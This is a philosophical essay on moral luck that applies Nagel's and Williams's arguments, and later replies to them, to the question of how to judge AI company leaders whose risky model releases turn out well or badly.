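# Moral luck and the judgement of AI leaders' risky decisions

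## The problem: blame that depends on luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when something beyond a person's control seems to affect how much praise or blame that person deserves. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) he expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms. Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979), first written in 1976 as a reply to Williams, set out the problem in the form that most later writers discuss.

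Suppose two leaders of AI companies each have a new model ready, with the same test results, advice and doubts, and each decides to release it. They live in separate histories that match up to the day of release, so neither release affects the other. In one history, a hostile user happens to find a weakness that no test available at the time would have revealed, and thousands of people die. In the other, nobody finds the weakness, and the model does useful work. The unlucky leader will face inquiries, lawsuits and probably public hatred, while the lucky one may well receive an award, even though they knew, wanted and did the same things up to the moment of release.

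Many people who compare the two leaders side by side will feel that they deserve the same verdict. That feeling reflects what philosophers call the control principle, the claim that we can morally judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the corollary that two people should not receive different moral assessments if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control. The two leaders differ only because of a stranger's lucky guess at a keyboard, so by the corollary one deserves as much blame as the other.

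Everyday cases support the principle. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, you no longer feel the urge to blame her. If two drivers take every precaution and one of them hits a dog that runs under the wheels, few people would think that driver is worse than the other. Immanuel Kant expressed the same idea when he wrote that a good will would still shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing.

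On Nagel's definition, moral luck occurs when a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond their control, yet we still treat them, in that respect, as an object of moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the judgement must be correct. This condition matters because the dispute is over whether people are right to blame the unlucky more, not whether they do.

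He distinguished four kinds of luck, to which later writers gave most of the names:

- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out, once the agent has done all that was in their control.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person has to face, such as happening to run an AI company in the years when its models become dangerous.
- Constitutive luck is luck in one's own temperament and abilities, such as a cautious nature.
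- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that led a person to choose as they did.

Only resultant luck separates the two leaders. If it can rightly change how much praise or blame someone deserves, then resultant moral luck exists.

Most of the debate has followed Nagel in equating luck with lack of control. In ordinary speech, luck also involves something improbable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* points out that this morning's sunrise was outside everyone's control, but nobody would call it lucky. In Nagel's sense, a leader whose fairly safe release goes well has had good resultant luck, even if that was by far the most likely outcome.

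### Drivers and gunmen

Nagel imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the bad brakes contribute to the child's death, the driver will blame himself for that death. If no child runs out, he has a skipped inspection to reproach himself with, and he will probably never think of it again. The negligence is identical, and he has no say in where children run. Two drunk drivers whose cars swerve on to the pavement make the same point at a higher level of fault, if one pavement is empty and the other is not. (A driver who was not negligent at all will still feel terrible, a response Williams called agent-regret, but Nagel does not count that as moral luck, since the driver has nothing to blame himself for.)

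The other famous pair of cases comes from the law. Two people shoot at their victims with the same intention and the same care. One victim dies, while the other survives because he is wearing a bulletproof vest or a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Courts generally punish attempted murder less than murder, so the second shooter can get a shorter sentence because of luck.

These verdicts conflict with the corollary about pairs. The drivers differ only in something outside their control, and so do the gunmen, yet most people blame one member of each pair more. Nagel suggests that in such cases overall culpability behaves like the product of the degree of fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This explains why the driver who was not at fault is not blamed, since zero fault times any harm is zero. Read strictly, the formula also gives zero blame to a drunk driver who gets home without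 hitting anyone. Nagel does not believe that, so the formula is better treated as a rough pattern.

The drivers are closer to the AI leaders than the gunmen are, because they only take a risk, while the gunmen want someone dead. But driving drunk or on bad brakes has no merit, whereas a released model may do a great deal of good. A release looks more like the choices under uncertainty that Nagel finds in politics, or like Williams's example of a painter, modelled on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art.

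### Why Nagel thinks the problem stays

Nagel rejects the suggestion that the drivers show the control principle to be false. He argues that people don't hold the principle as a generalisation from a few clear cases, which a new case could overturn. When somebody points out a further way in which a person lacked control (the child simply happened to be there), that observation itself weakens the blame. He compares this to scepticism about knowledge, where the sceptic keeps asking the ordinary questions people use to check a claim and ends up doubting whether anyone knows anything. In both cases the trouble comes from taking an ordinary standard seriously.

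Or perhaps the principle is true and our habits of blame are mistaken, so that both truck drivers deserve blame for the brakes and nothing else. Adam Smith held a view of this sort in the eighteenth century, though he conceded that hardly anyone's feelings follow it. It is an attractive answer to resultant luck, but Nagel worries that the principle also rules out blame for much more than results. Luck affects decisions too. In an example he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a coughing fit can interrupt a decision just as a bird can stop a bullet. Luck also affects character, since nobody picks their own temperament, and circumstances, since a man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life had he moved to Argentina in 1930. Every choice also has causes that the chooser did not arrange. Nagel concludes that the area left for legitimate moral judgement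 shrinks to "an extensionless point". The principle would then excuse not only the unlucky driver but everyone, including a leader who knowingly releases a dangerous model for the sake of a bonus.

Nagel has some sympathy with the reply that people are responsible for what they actually did, luck included, but he objects that it doesn't explain the appeal of the control principle. He traces that appeal to the nature of blame. To blame a person is to judge *him*, which is more than finding it unfortunate that certain events took place. But the more we learn about what produced an action, the more the person looks like part of a long sequence of events, and we can't blame events. Nagel thinks that in a sense the problem has no solution, and he admits that he has no account of agency that would solve it.

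Someone who cares only about results should perhaps worry less than Nagel's conclusion suggests. His argument gets its force from moving from results to decisions, from decisions to character, and so on, and one can try to stop it at the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most writers end up somewhere in the middle, and that one natural stopping place is between results and everything else. Whoever stops there has to explain why luck in results leaves blame unchanged when luck in character and circumstance does not. The two leaders are a clean test of that boundary because they are defined as having the same character, situation and past.

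### The act, the person and the result

"That release was a catastrophe" can express at least three different judgements, and arguments about AI companies often slide between them.

It may mean that the result was bad. Thousands of deaths are worse than none, and one can say so without judging the leader, just as one can call an earthquake bad without judging anyone. In this sense there is no puzzle about the two leaders, because one outcome was far worse.

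Or it may mean that releasing was the wrong thing to do. Philosophers disagree about which facts make an act right or wrong. Some think the right act is the one that actually leads to the best results, which implies that the lucky leader acted rightly and the unlucky one wrongly. Others think rightness depends on the reasons available at the time, which implies that both acted rightly or both acted wrongly.

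Or it may mean that the leader deserves blame. The control principle is most compelling when applied to this judgement, and moral luck is mainly a problem about it. Whether a leader deserves blame is a separate question from whether the act was right. A leader whose staff falsified the safety tests may do the wrong thing and deserve no blame. A leader who ignores the tests, releases to lift the share price and by sheer chance picks the safer course has done something right, at least by the standard of results, but still deserves a good deal of blame.

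Blame is also ambiguous, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with the drunk drivers. Saying that the driver who killed a child is more to blame than the driver who got home could mean that he has more to answer for, namely a death, or that he is a worse person. It is not obvious that one implies the other, and the encyclopedia says it is hard to tell which Nagel was asking about.

### Release or hold

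A single case with fixed numbers makes it easier to compare ways of judging leaders. Suppose a company has finished a model and can either release it or hold it back. If the company releases it, the chance of a disaster is 5%. If the company holds it back, the chance is still 2%, because a rival may release a similar model. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Choice | Disaster | No disaster |
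|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 in 100 | 95 in 100 |
| Hold | 2 in 100 | 98 in 100 |

Releasing raises the chance of disaster by three percentage points, but a 2% risk remains even if the leader holds. Most leaders who release at these odds will see no disaster, and a few who hold will see one anyway. The table leaves out the benefits of release, so it does not by itself show that releasing is wrong. The extra risk might be worth taking if the benefits were large enough relative to the harm a disaster would do.

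Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen apparently unnamed sources, who described debates in and around the two companies in November 2026 over whether to stop releasing their most capable models to the public and keep them for internal use. Some of the people involved wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is a second reason, besides the presence of rivals, why holding a model back is unlikely to be free of risk.

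The worry about rivals also has a real counterpart. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this collective action problem was the company's main justification for the substantially rewritten version it issued on 24 February 2026. The argument suits a company that would rather not pause, which is a reason to examine it but not proof that it is wrong. It is also stronger than anything in the invented example, because it implies that stopping alone could raise the risk, whereas in the example holding still lowers the risk, though by less than one might hope.

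Anyone judging a leader in such a case must decide what information to use. Judging *ex ante* means using only what was known or could have been known when the decision was made. Judging *ex post* means also using knowledge of how things turned out. Because the ex ante standard includes what could have been known, a leader cannot escape blame by skipping the tests. The date of the verdict does not matter, so a commission sitting ten years after a disaster can still judge ex ante if it ignores what it knows about the disaster. Blame can also come before any result. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, accusing AI labs of "gambling with our lives".

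Four standards for judging the leader compete in the debates over such decisions:

- Outcome standard: judge the leader by what actually happened.
- Expected-effect standard: judge the leader by how the choice changed the probabilities of good and bad results, on the evidence available.
- Counterfactual standard: judge the leader by comparing what happened with what would have happened in this same case under another choice.
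- Reasoning standard: judge the leader by how the decision was reached, including the evidence sought, the dissent heard and the interests at work.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), a computer science paper, expresses an idea close to the expected-effect standard in mathematics. It defines blameworthiness relative to a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns each possible result a number for how good it is. One can then compare actions by their expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. This calculation does not require knowing the actual result, so an observer could apply the expected-effect standard on the day of the release. The same is true of the reasoning standard, but the outcome and counterfactual standards require knowing what happened next.

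## The view that outcomes can condemn or vindicate

Anyone who judges leaders by results cannot say whether a leader chose well until the results are known. Nagel thought this was unavoidable for a large class of choices under uncertainty, in which someone stakes a great deal on a result that nobody can foresee. Several of his examples come from politics. Many people will see the wait as a defect of judging by results.

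In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, signed the Munich agreement, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Nagel thinks that if Hitler had died of a heart attack soon after occupying it, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Munich would not be the moral disaster that made him notorious. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian officers, persuaded their troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I. Had they overthrown him and set up a constitutional government, they would be heroes. They failed, and Nagel thinks they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments of the soldiers who had followed them. The American founders had better luck, but if their revolution had ended in slaughter and harsher rule, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their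 compatriots. They would still have made a noble attempt, and might not have regretted it even on the way to the scaffold.

### What a person has done

Nagel argues that people in such cases may have no option that would put them beyond reproach whatever followed, because "how things turn out determines what he has done". Someone who carries a person out of a burning building has done something different from someone who tries just as hard but drops the person from a twelfth-storey window. If we judge people for what they do, and the result helps to determine what they did, then we cannot fully judge them until we know the result. On the day of a release, we can say only that the leader in the earlier example took a 5% risk of disaster. A year later, we can also say whether she gave a great many people a useful tool or helped to kill thousands of them.

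Nagel accepts that we can judge a decision ex ante, by what the person could have known, but denies that this is the whole assessment. Our habits of praise fit his view about as well as our habits of blame. He points out that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for being wrong, however brilliant the reasoning.

Nagel argues that judging by outcomes need not mean changing one's mind in hindsight, because we can state the verdict beforehand in conditional form. A parent who has left the bath running with the baby in it knows, while racing up the stairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. A revolutionary knows that he will be responsible for a great deal of useless suffering if he fails and will be justified if he succeeds. Anyone else could make the same conditional judgements, before or after the event. On the day of release, a member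 of the AI company's board could write down a verdict for each outcome, then apply the one that fits a year later without having changed her mind.

The reply answers the charge of hindsight but is weaker against the charge of unfairness. A teacher can announce on Monday that she will punish whichever pupil draws the short straw on Friday. Even if she sticks to this, the pupil doesn't deserve the punishment. So anyone who defends the outcome standard still has to explain why results affect what people deserve when drawing a straw doesn't. The best answer in Nagel's essay is about what a person has done. The pupil only drew a straw, whereas the leader's own choice led to the deaths.

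### How a gamble turns from blame to praise

Nagel's rough formula multiplies fault by harm. Suppose the driver with unchecked brakes has a fault of 2 on some scale. If he causes a collision with a seriousness of 10, his blame is 20, and if the collision is twice as bad, his blame is 40. Since neither fault nor harm can be less than zero, no result could earn him praise under this formula.

The Decembrists could have earned praise if their revolt had succeeded. Nagel admits that the formula, which multiplies fault by the seriousness of the outcome, explains such decisions less easily, because the overall judgement can change from positive to negative with the result. Counting good results as positive and bad ones as negative does not solve the problem, because a drunk driver who happened to run down an armed robber during a robbery would then deserve praise, and more of it the drunker he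 was.

The revolutionaries seem to differ from the drunk driver in that they were aiming at the good result, and for the sake of other people. Getting home without hitting anyone is not a purpose that could make drunk driving worthwhile. Nagel does not give this explanation, but it fits his examples, and it suggests when a good outcome could turn blame for releasing an AI model into praise. A leader who took the risk to speed up medical research, and whose model did so, has some claim to credit. The claim is much weaker if the leader mainly wanted market share and did not expect the medical benefits, even though patients benefit just as much.

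Munich is also an awkward case because Hitler started the war, so people who blame Chamberlain for it hold him responsible for harm that someone else did after he gave way. By the same reasoning, they could blame an AI leader who held back a model if a rival then released a similar one and caused a disaster. How much of the harm such a leader is responsible for depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the outcome alone does not show.

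### Gauguin's bet

Williams made a bolder claim for success in his own *Moral Luck*, whose revised text Information Philosopher reproduces. His painter, whom he calls Gauguin, cares about his family and knows that neglecting them will be grim, but leaves so that he can really live as a painter. Nobody can foresee whether he has the gift. Williams holds that only success will justify the choice. Success would give Gauguin a basis for thinking that he was justified, while failure would mean that he did the wrong thing and has no such basis. The justification is retrospective because the success that provides it does not yet exist when he chooses.

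To support this, Williams looks for a rule that could have justified Gauguin in advance. A rule that great artists may neglect their families does not help someone who cannot yet know whether he is a great artist. If the rule covers anyone convinced of his own greatness, it rewards obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams thinks requiring a *reasonable* conviction is no better, since it is unclear what would count as reasonable in such a case, for example whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

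That last step applies poorly to AI. A leader can ask people to test a model before its release, wait for their findings and listen to them. The tests will miss things, as they did in the case of the two leaders, but a leader's belief that a model is safe can still be more or less reasonable. This weakens Williams's reason for letting success justify a decision.

He also distinguishes between kinds of failure. If Gauguin is injured on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again, his family has suffered for nothing, and he has no justification. But the injury doesn't prove him wrong, because his talent was never tested. Luck of this kind is extrinsic to the project. Intrinsic luck, in his case, is mostly whether he turns out to be a gifted painter. If he reaches Tahiti, paints for years and proves to have no great gift, the project itself has failed, and he is unjustified.

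Intrinsic luck can come from outside the agent. Williams's other example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for Count Vronsky. The affair breaks down because too much comes to depend on it. This is a failure of her project itself, though Vronsky and the society around them are partly the cause. Williams says it would also have been an intrinsic failure if Vronsky had killed himself, but an extrinsic misfortune if he had died in an accident.

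### Does success justify, or only comfort?

Williams uses regret to explain why success can justify a choice, rather than just please the person who succeeds. He thinks that after most decisions, a sensible person looks back mainly at how well he deliberated, because he will face similar choices and can deliberate better next time. But a few decisions shape the life from which the person will later judge them. If Gauguin succeeds, he looks back from a life that gets much of its meaning from painting, so he cannot fundamentally regret the choice that led to it. If he fails, he regrets the choice and has no such life to look back from.

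Nagel replied that this may show only that Gauguin's deepest feelings are not moral ones. If the judgement were moral, Gauguin could have said before he left that success would justify him and failure would make the act unforgivable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the idea of retrospective justification. It argues that whether Gauguin's decision was rational depends on what he had reason to believe when he made it, and that if he had never painted and simply had a feeling of greatness, that counts against him even if he turns out to be right.

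Dan-Cohen (2008), in *Luck and Identity*, accepts that a successful Gauguin could not coherently regret his choice, but denies that this justifies it. Painting has become part of who Gauguin is, so wishing the choice undone would mean wishing to be somebody else. A person can be unable to regret a choice without having any reason to approve of it. The founder of an AI company that has taken up most of his adult life may likewise be sincerely unable to wish he had never started it. On Dan-Cohen's account, this reflects who he has become and is not evidence that he was entitled to take the risk.

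Regret can also fade for poor reasons. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, imagines a Gauguin whose work comes to very little and who at first regrets his journey, but then decides it was worthwhile anyway and stops regretting it. Lang considers six readings of what Gauguin's justification might be and finds fault with all of them.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic failures of an AI gamble

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic luck is useful even if one rejects the argument about regret. Suppose a company builds a powerful model because its leader believes a new safety method will keep the model under control. If the method does not work, the failure is intrinsic, because the leader was betting on the method. If a war cuts off the company's electricity halfway through training, the failure is extrinsic. The company has wasted a lot of money and perhaps spurred on its rivals, but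 nobody has learned whether the bet was good. In Williams's terms, this second failure leaves the leader's decision without a justification but does not make it unjustified.

Most failures would be harder to sort. If the method works but managers switch part of it off to meet a deadline, the failure is still intrinsic, going by Anna's case, because a project can fail through the people it relied on. Or spies might steal the model, and a foreign state might use it in an attack. If the project was to build a powerful model safely, then keeping thieves out was part of it. If the project was only to show that the method works, the theft was an outside accident. The verdict depends on how widely one describes the project, and a leader will be tempted to describe it narrowly once something has gone wrong. A company could reduce that temptation by publishing, before the release, a list of the dangers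 it claims to have under control.

Success can also be extrinsic. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that if Gauguin's paintings had been mediocre but an eccentric critic had made them speak to people, Gauguin would be neither justified nor unjustified. The luckier of the two leaders seems to be in a similar position. Her model had a dangerous weakness, and no hostile user happened to find it. If she was betting that the model was safe, she lost the bet but escaped the consequences. This stricter version of the outcome standard requires somebody to find out why nothing went wrong, which will usually take an investigation.

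Under the stricter version, the unlucky leader is unjustified because the weakness in her model was intrinsic to the project, even though no test available at the time would have revealed it.

Williams may not have meant his argument to cover every risky decision. He says that his cases are distinguished by the place the project comes to have in the agent's life, and not only by their high risk. Callcut's *What are we?* (2018) quotes him as saying that if all his work had one theme, it was authenticity and self-expression, and the Gauguin essay fits that description. Releasing a new AI model every few months is an ordinary, repeated kind of decision, for which Williams thought people rightly look back on their deliberations. Founding an AI company, or staking its whole future on one safety method, is closer to Gauguin's decision to leave for Tahiti.

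### What Williams changed in the postscript

In a 1993 postscript, Williams wrote that his original formulations may have encouraged some misunderstandings. He suggested using "ethics" for the general business of regulating how people live together, and keeping "morality" for one local system of ideas that puts special emphasis on resisting luck. He still thought that part of the point of morality in this narrow sense was to shelter people from luck.

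On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the distinction allows Williams to deny that moral luck exists. The control principle is built into morality, so luck cannot alter a strictly moral verdict, but moral verdicts are then not supreme. Our overall judgement of Gauguin's decision can still depend on how his painting went, and Williams thinks we have more reason to care about that wider judgement. He already leaned this way in places in the original essay, where he allowed that Gauguin's justification might not be a moral one.

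Williams therefore offers weak support for the claim that a disaster makes a leader more blameworthy. His later view is closer to saying that outcomes do not change moral blame, and that moral blame matters less than we suppose. He doubted that calling criticism "moral" made much difference to the person being criticised. In a passage that Lang quotes from the postscript, he asks what comfort it would be, if everyone including himself hated and despised him, to hear that these reactions were not moral ones. Lang finds this puzzling, because if it makes no difference whether criticism is moral, it is hard to see what Gauguin gains by escaping moral criticism.

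### Moore, Walker and Hartman

Writers who think that results do change how much blame a person deserves have to find other support. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports several attempts.

We resent people who cause harm more than people who try and fail, we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves, and when we face a decision we feel that its consequences affect its moral quality. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, thinks the best explanation of these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more to blame. He also thinks that the control principle gets its appeal from a different idea. When we say in ordinary life that a result was lucky, we mean that it was freakish, far from what normally happens. A gunman whose bullet flies straight and hits its target isn't lucky in this sense, although he had no control over the wind. It would be luck if a sudden, violent gust turned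 the bullet aside.

By this measure, a leader whose release had a 95% chance of going well, and did go well, was not lucky and can take credit for it. A release that ended in disaster is harder to judge. A one-in-20 chance is unlikely but not freakish, so Moore could blame a leader who knowingly took that risk for the resulting deaths. He might blame the leader less if the harm came through a bizarre chain of accidents. His appeal to feelings is the weak point, because psychologists have offered other explanations for them. For example, people who see a bad result may wrongly infer that the person was careless.

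Margaret Urban Walker attacks the picture of a person behind the control principle. She argues that an agent who answered only for what she controlled would be of little use to anyone, because other people's needs are rarely under our control. Friends are dependable when they accept that their "responsibilities outrun control", and without such people a great deal of caring, healing and cleaning up would not get done. This criticism applies to a leader who tells the victims of a disaster that the odds had been good and goes back to work. But Walker's argument better supports claims about what a leader owes people after a disaster than the claim that the decision deserves more blame. The company may have to pay, repair and apologise even if its leader is no guiltier than a luckier rival.

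Robert Hartman argued in 2017 that if we accept that luck in circumstances can affect blame, we have reason to accept that luck in results can too. He describes three people who each plan a murder and have one chance to shoot. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. If luck in circumstances can affect blame, Hartman says, we should think Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target, though they have the same intentions and plans and a stray event makes the difference. Much the same is true of Off-Target and Bulls-Eye, so we have reason to think Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

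One can answer that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally to blame, since both were fully set on murder. Luck in circumstances seems to matter most clearly in a different sort of case, such as that of the man who moved to Argentina and never became a camp officer. He formed no wicked plan, so he is a poor parallel for a gunman who fires and misses. This weakens Hartman's parallel, but anyone who draws the line at results still has to defend drawing it there.

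Michael Otsuka's defence seems to fit AI leaders best of those that the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. He replaces the control principle with a weaker one, on which people can be blameworthy only if they had enough control to have been entirely blameless. Once someone freely takes a risk that she could have declined, her blame can increase with the harm. A careful driver who hits a dog is therefore not to blame, but a reckless driver who hits one may be more to blame than a reckless driver who gets home safely. AI leaders who release dangerous models usually could have chosen not to. But the principle only allows blame to increase with harm, so Otsuka needs a further reason to think that it does. His reason is that the dead dog's owner may reasonably resent the driver more. A critic can reply that the extra resentment is understandable but not deserved.

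### Risks that no result can justify

Nagel does not think history can justify every action after the fact. He writes that some are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that "no results can make them all right". He gives no examples and sets no threshold.

A man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger to win a bet for charity. The chamber is empty and the charity gets its money, but he has surely done something appalling. The objection cannot be that he was likely to kill the stranger, because the chance was only one in six.

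The stranger's lack of consent can't be the whole explanation. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk without asking them, and nobody thinks an ordinary drive to work is unjustifiable. The American revolutionaries also put many people at risk who wanted no revolution, yet Nagel still lets the result count for or against them. The size and purpose of the risk must also matter, as must whether a safer way was available.

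One of Williams's examples comes closer to AI. A trustee who looks after money for infants may not gamble with it, even if they would get all the winnings, and even though he could take the same gamble with his own money. If the gamble pays off, Williams says, success will not even begin to remove the objection. The infants still have a complaint, even if the trustee meant well and they are now richer, because the money was not his to risk. Nagel's verdict on Munich is partly similar, since Chamberlain would have betrayed the Czechs even if Hitler had died in time. Jacob Coxon made this type of complaint when he left Anthropic and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, and a run of good luck would not answer it.

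An AI leader might protest that nobody appointed him a trustee. This helps him very little, because a stranger has even less right to gamble with the infants' money. A better reply is that a trustee can leave the money somewhere safe, while in the release example some danger remains even if the company holds back. If every bank might fail, moving the money may be sensible, and it may even be a duty if it reduces the overall danger. The trustee's objection therefore applies to the danger that the leader *adds*, which in that example is three percentage points. The objection would also be somewhat weaker if an elected legislature had approved the release, although people in other countries would still have had no say.

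If the possible catastrophe would kill everybody, there is a further reason not to let success vindicate the gamble. Anyone left to judge the leader would be living in a future where the gamble succeeded, so judging by results would always vindicate the leader.

Nagel's limit seems to cover a leader who knowingly adds a substantial chance of mass death, for people who had no say in it, when a less dangerous course was open. It can hardly cover a chance of one in a billion, or it would rule out much ordinary industry. Neither Nagel nor Williams says where between those two the line falls, and people who agree about the principle may still disagree about a particular release because they disagree about the odds. Wherever the line falls, the limit prevents a good result from clearing the leader but does not prevent a bad result from adding to the blame. Someone who accepts it could consistently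 condemn a reckless leader whose model did no harm, and condemn another more heavily because her model killed thousands.

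## The view that luck in outcomes leaves blame unchanged

Philosophers who deny resultant moral luck would blame two equally reckless leaders equally, even if one model did no harm and the other killed thousands. They can grieve for the dead as much as anyone, but they think what each leader deserved was settled by the time she released her model, because everything afterwards depended on other people and on chance. For the same reason, they would not credit a reckless leader for a good result or blame a careful one for a disaster.

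Nearly everyone reacts more strongly to a leader whose model has caused deaths than to one who took the same risk and caused none, so anyone who holds this view has to explain what the deaths change, if not blame.

### Scope and degree

Michael Zimmerman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, grants that a man who carries out a plan to harm someone is responsible for more things than a man whose identical plan fails by luck. He distinguishes the scope of responsibility, meaning the things a person is responsible for, from its degree, meaning how blameworthy the person is. Two people can differ in scope and still be equally blameworthy, and Zimmerman thinks the control principle applies to degree.

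On this view, the unlucky leader is responsible for thousands of deaths and the lucky leader for none, but they are equally blameworthy if the release was reckless, and neither is to blame if it was reasonable. Khoury, in a handbook chapter also called *Moral Luck*, quotes Zimmerman's summary: "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing".

Nagel's rough formula multiplies fault by harm, which oddly implies that a drunk driver who gets home safely deserves no blame. Zimmerman could therefore reply that fault determines how blameworthy a driver is, while harm only determines what he is to blame for. On this view, the driver who gets home safely is as blameworthy as the driver who killed a child, although he has no death to answer for.

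Nagel's remark that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for being wrong also becomes somewhat less persuasive, because a prize can honour a discovery without implying that the winner reasoned better than a rival whose equally sensible hunch proved wrong.

Being responsible for more wrongs usually makes a person worse. A leader who knowingly releases five dangerous models seems more blameworthy than a leader who releases one, but she also made five bad choices. Zimmerman's distinction allows that risking thousands of lives is worse than risking one, since a leader can know the stakes before she decides. It rules out only differences in blame that come from chance after the decision.

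A case from the pandemic shows that people must be blamed for taking risks, not just for intending harm. In *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy*, Hill (2022) discusses two characters invented by the philosopher Roger Crisp. Lucky Linda and Unlucky Ulla each break lockdown and drive several hundred miles to visit a father in a care home, without knowing that they carry the coronavirus. Linda infects nobody, while Ulla infects her father, and the virus spreads through the home and kills several people. Crisp treats the two women as moral equals because their intentions were identical. Hill replies that neither intended any harm, so if only intentions counted, both would be as innocent as someone who stayed at home out of concern for others. They are blameworthy because they knew the danger and had control over the decision to go. Hardly any AI leader intends a catastrophe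 either, so a version of the view based only on intentions would excuse almost all of them.

### Results as evidence

If results leave blame unchanged, it is puzzling that they seem to matter so much. Philosophers including Norvin Richards, Nicholas Rescher and Judith Jarvis Thomson have offered versions of what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the epistemic argument, which concerns what we can know.

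We can rarely see how firmly a gunman had made up his mind. If his victim dies, that is some evidence that he was committed to a definite plan. If he misses, he may have hesitated or aimed wide. So we condemn the killer with more confidence than the gunman who missed. If we knew that both had the same intention and resolve, we would no longer be inclined to treat them differently.

When people take risks, others usually can't see how much care they took. After a disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that the leader cut corners, since careless releases go wrong more often than careful ones. But that suspicion is about what she did before the release, and better evidence about her conduct could confirm or remove it. Suppose investigators obtain the test reports, emails and board minutes of the lucky and unlucky leaders' companies and find that they match page for page. On the epistemic argument,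 the investigators then have no reason to blame the unlucky leader more, because the disaster mattered only as evidence of facts they now have.

The epistemic argument fits Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery's experimental finding that people who compare a lucky and an unlucky agent who acted alike tend to blame both equally. But explaining why people blame the unlucky more does not prove them wrong to do it. Nagel tells readers that his truck drivers were equally negligent, and some still put more blame on the one who killed a child. A defender of the argument can reply that care and intention are usually hidden in ordinary life, so people form a habit of judging by outcomes, which may persist when a philosopher stipulates that nothing is hidden.

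This is plausible, though a believer in moral luck can say that the remaining reaction responds to a real difference in blame. The epistemic argument is most useful against Michael Moore, who relies on the claim that greater blameworthiness is the best explanation of our feelings. Once there is a decent rival explanation, the feelings alone give his view little support.

People may also wrongly assume that courts punish murder more than attempted murder because the murderer is guiltier. Courts can have practical reasons for the difference, such as the need to balance deterrence against privacy.

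### The coach's last shot

David Enoch, who had already co-written *The Case Against Moral Luck* with Andrei Marmor, offered a different sort of argument in *Playing the Hand You're Dealt* (2019). A basketball game is tied with a few seconds left, and the coach must choose who takes the final shot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one player makes this shot half the time and another a third of the time. The coach picks the better shooter, and he misses. She still chose well, and picking the weaker shooter would have been a bad choice even if he had scored and won the game.

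According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Enoch thinks we judge the coach by how well she chose in her circumstances, given the probabilities available to her. People therefore already ignore luck in results when they judge whether a choice was rational, so a moral judgement that ignores it is at least possible.

Enoch also tries to show that we have reason to care about judgements that set aside luck in outcomes. We assess people partly to learn what they will do next, and how a coach chooses is a better guide to her next choice than whether one shot went in. A board deciding whether to trust a leader with another model would do well to study how she decided about the last one.

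Some critics object to this appeal to prediction. The encyclopedia notes that people often do use past results to predict behaviour, rationally or not, and that Mitchell Berman's account of the purpose of blame leads to a different conclusion about outcomes. Prediction also seems too narrow a purpose for blame, since bereaved families may care far more about what the leader did to them than about what she will do with her next model.

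A missed shot wrongs nobody, but a disastrous release may leave thousands of families with a complaint, and this is where the comparison with the coach is weakest. Enoch might answer that the families' complaint is about the danger the leader put people in, and that the lucky leader put just as many people in the same danger. Those people have the same complaint against her, although they may never find out. This seems right about the danger, but it doesn't account for the things the families want from the leader only because somebody died.

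Williams would object at an earlier step in the argument, because he thinks success can make Gauguin's choice rational after the fact. But he did not make that claim about routine choices like picking a shooter.

### Why stop at results?

The hardest objection to the view concerns luck that comes before the choice. Suppose a physics teacher is as ambitious and as impatient with warnings as an AI leader who recklessly released a model. Years ago he applied to join the team that founded her company, but a spam filter blocked his application. If it had arrived, he would now run the company and would have released the model just as she did.

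The teacher and the leader differ because of a spam filter that neither of them controlled, so the corollary of the control principle implies that they deserve the same blame. But hardly anyone blames a physics teacher for a release he never made. If we think the leader deserves more blame than the teacher, we have let luck affect blame, and we can no longer exclude results simply because they are a matter of luck. The same problem arises in a case of Thomson's that Khoury retells, in which two judges are equally ready to take a bribe but only one ever receives an offer.

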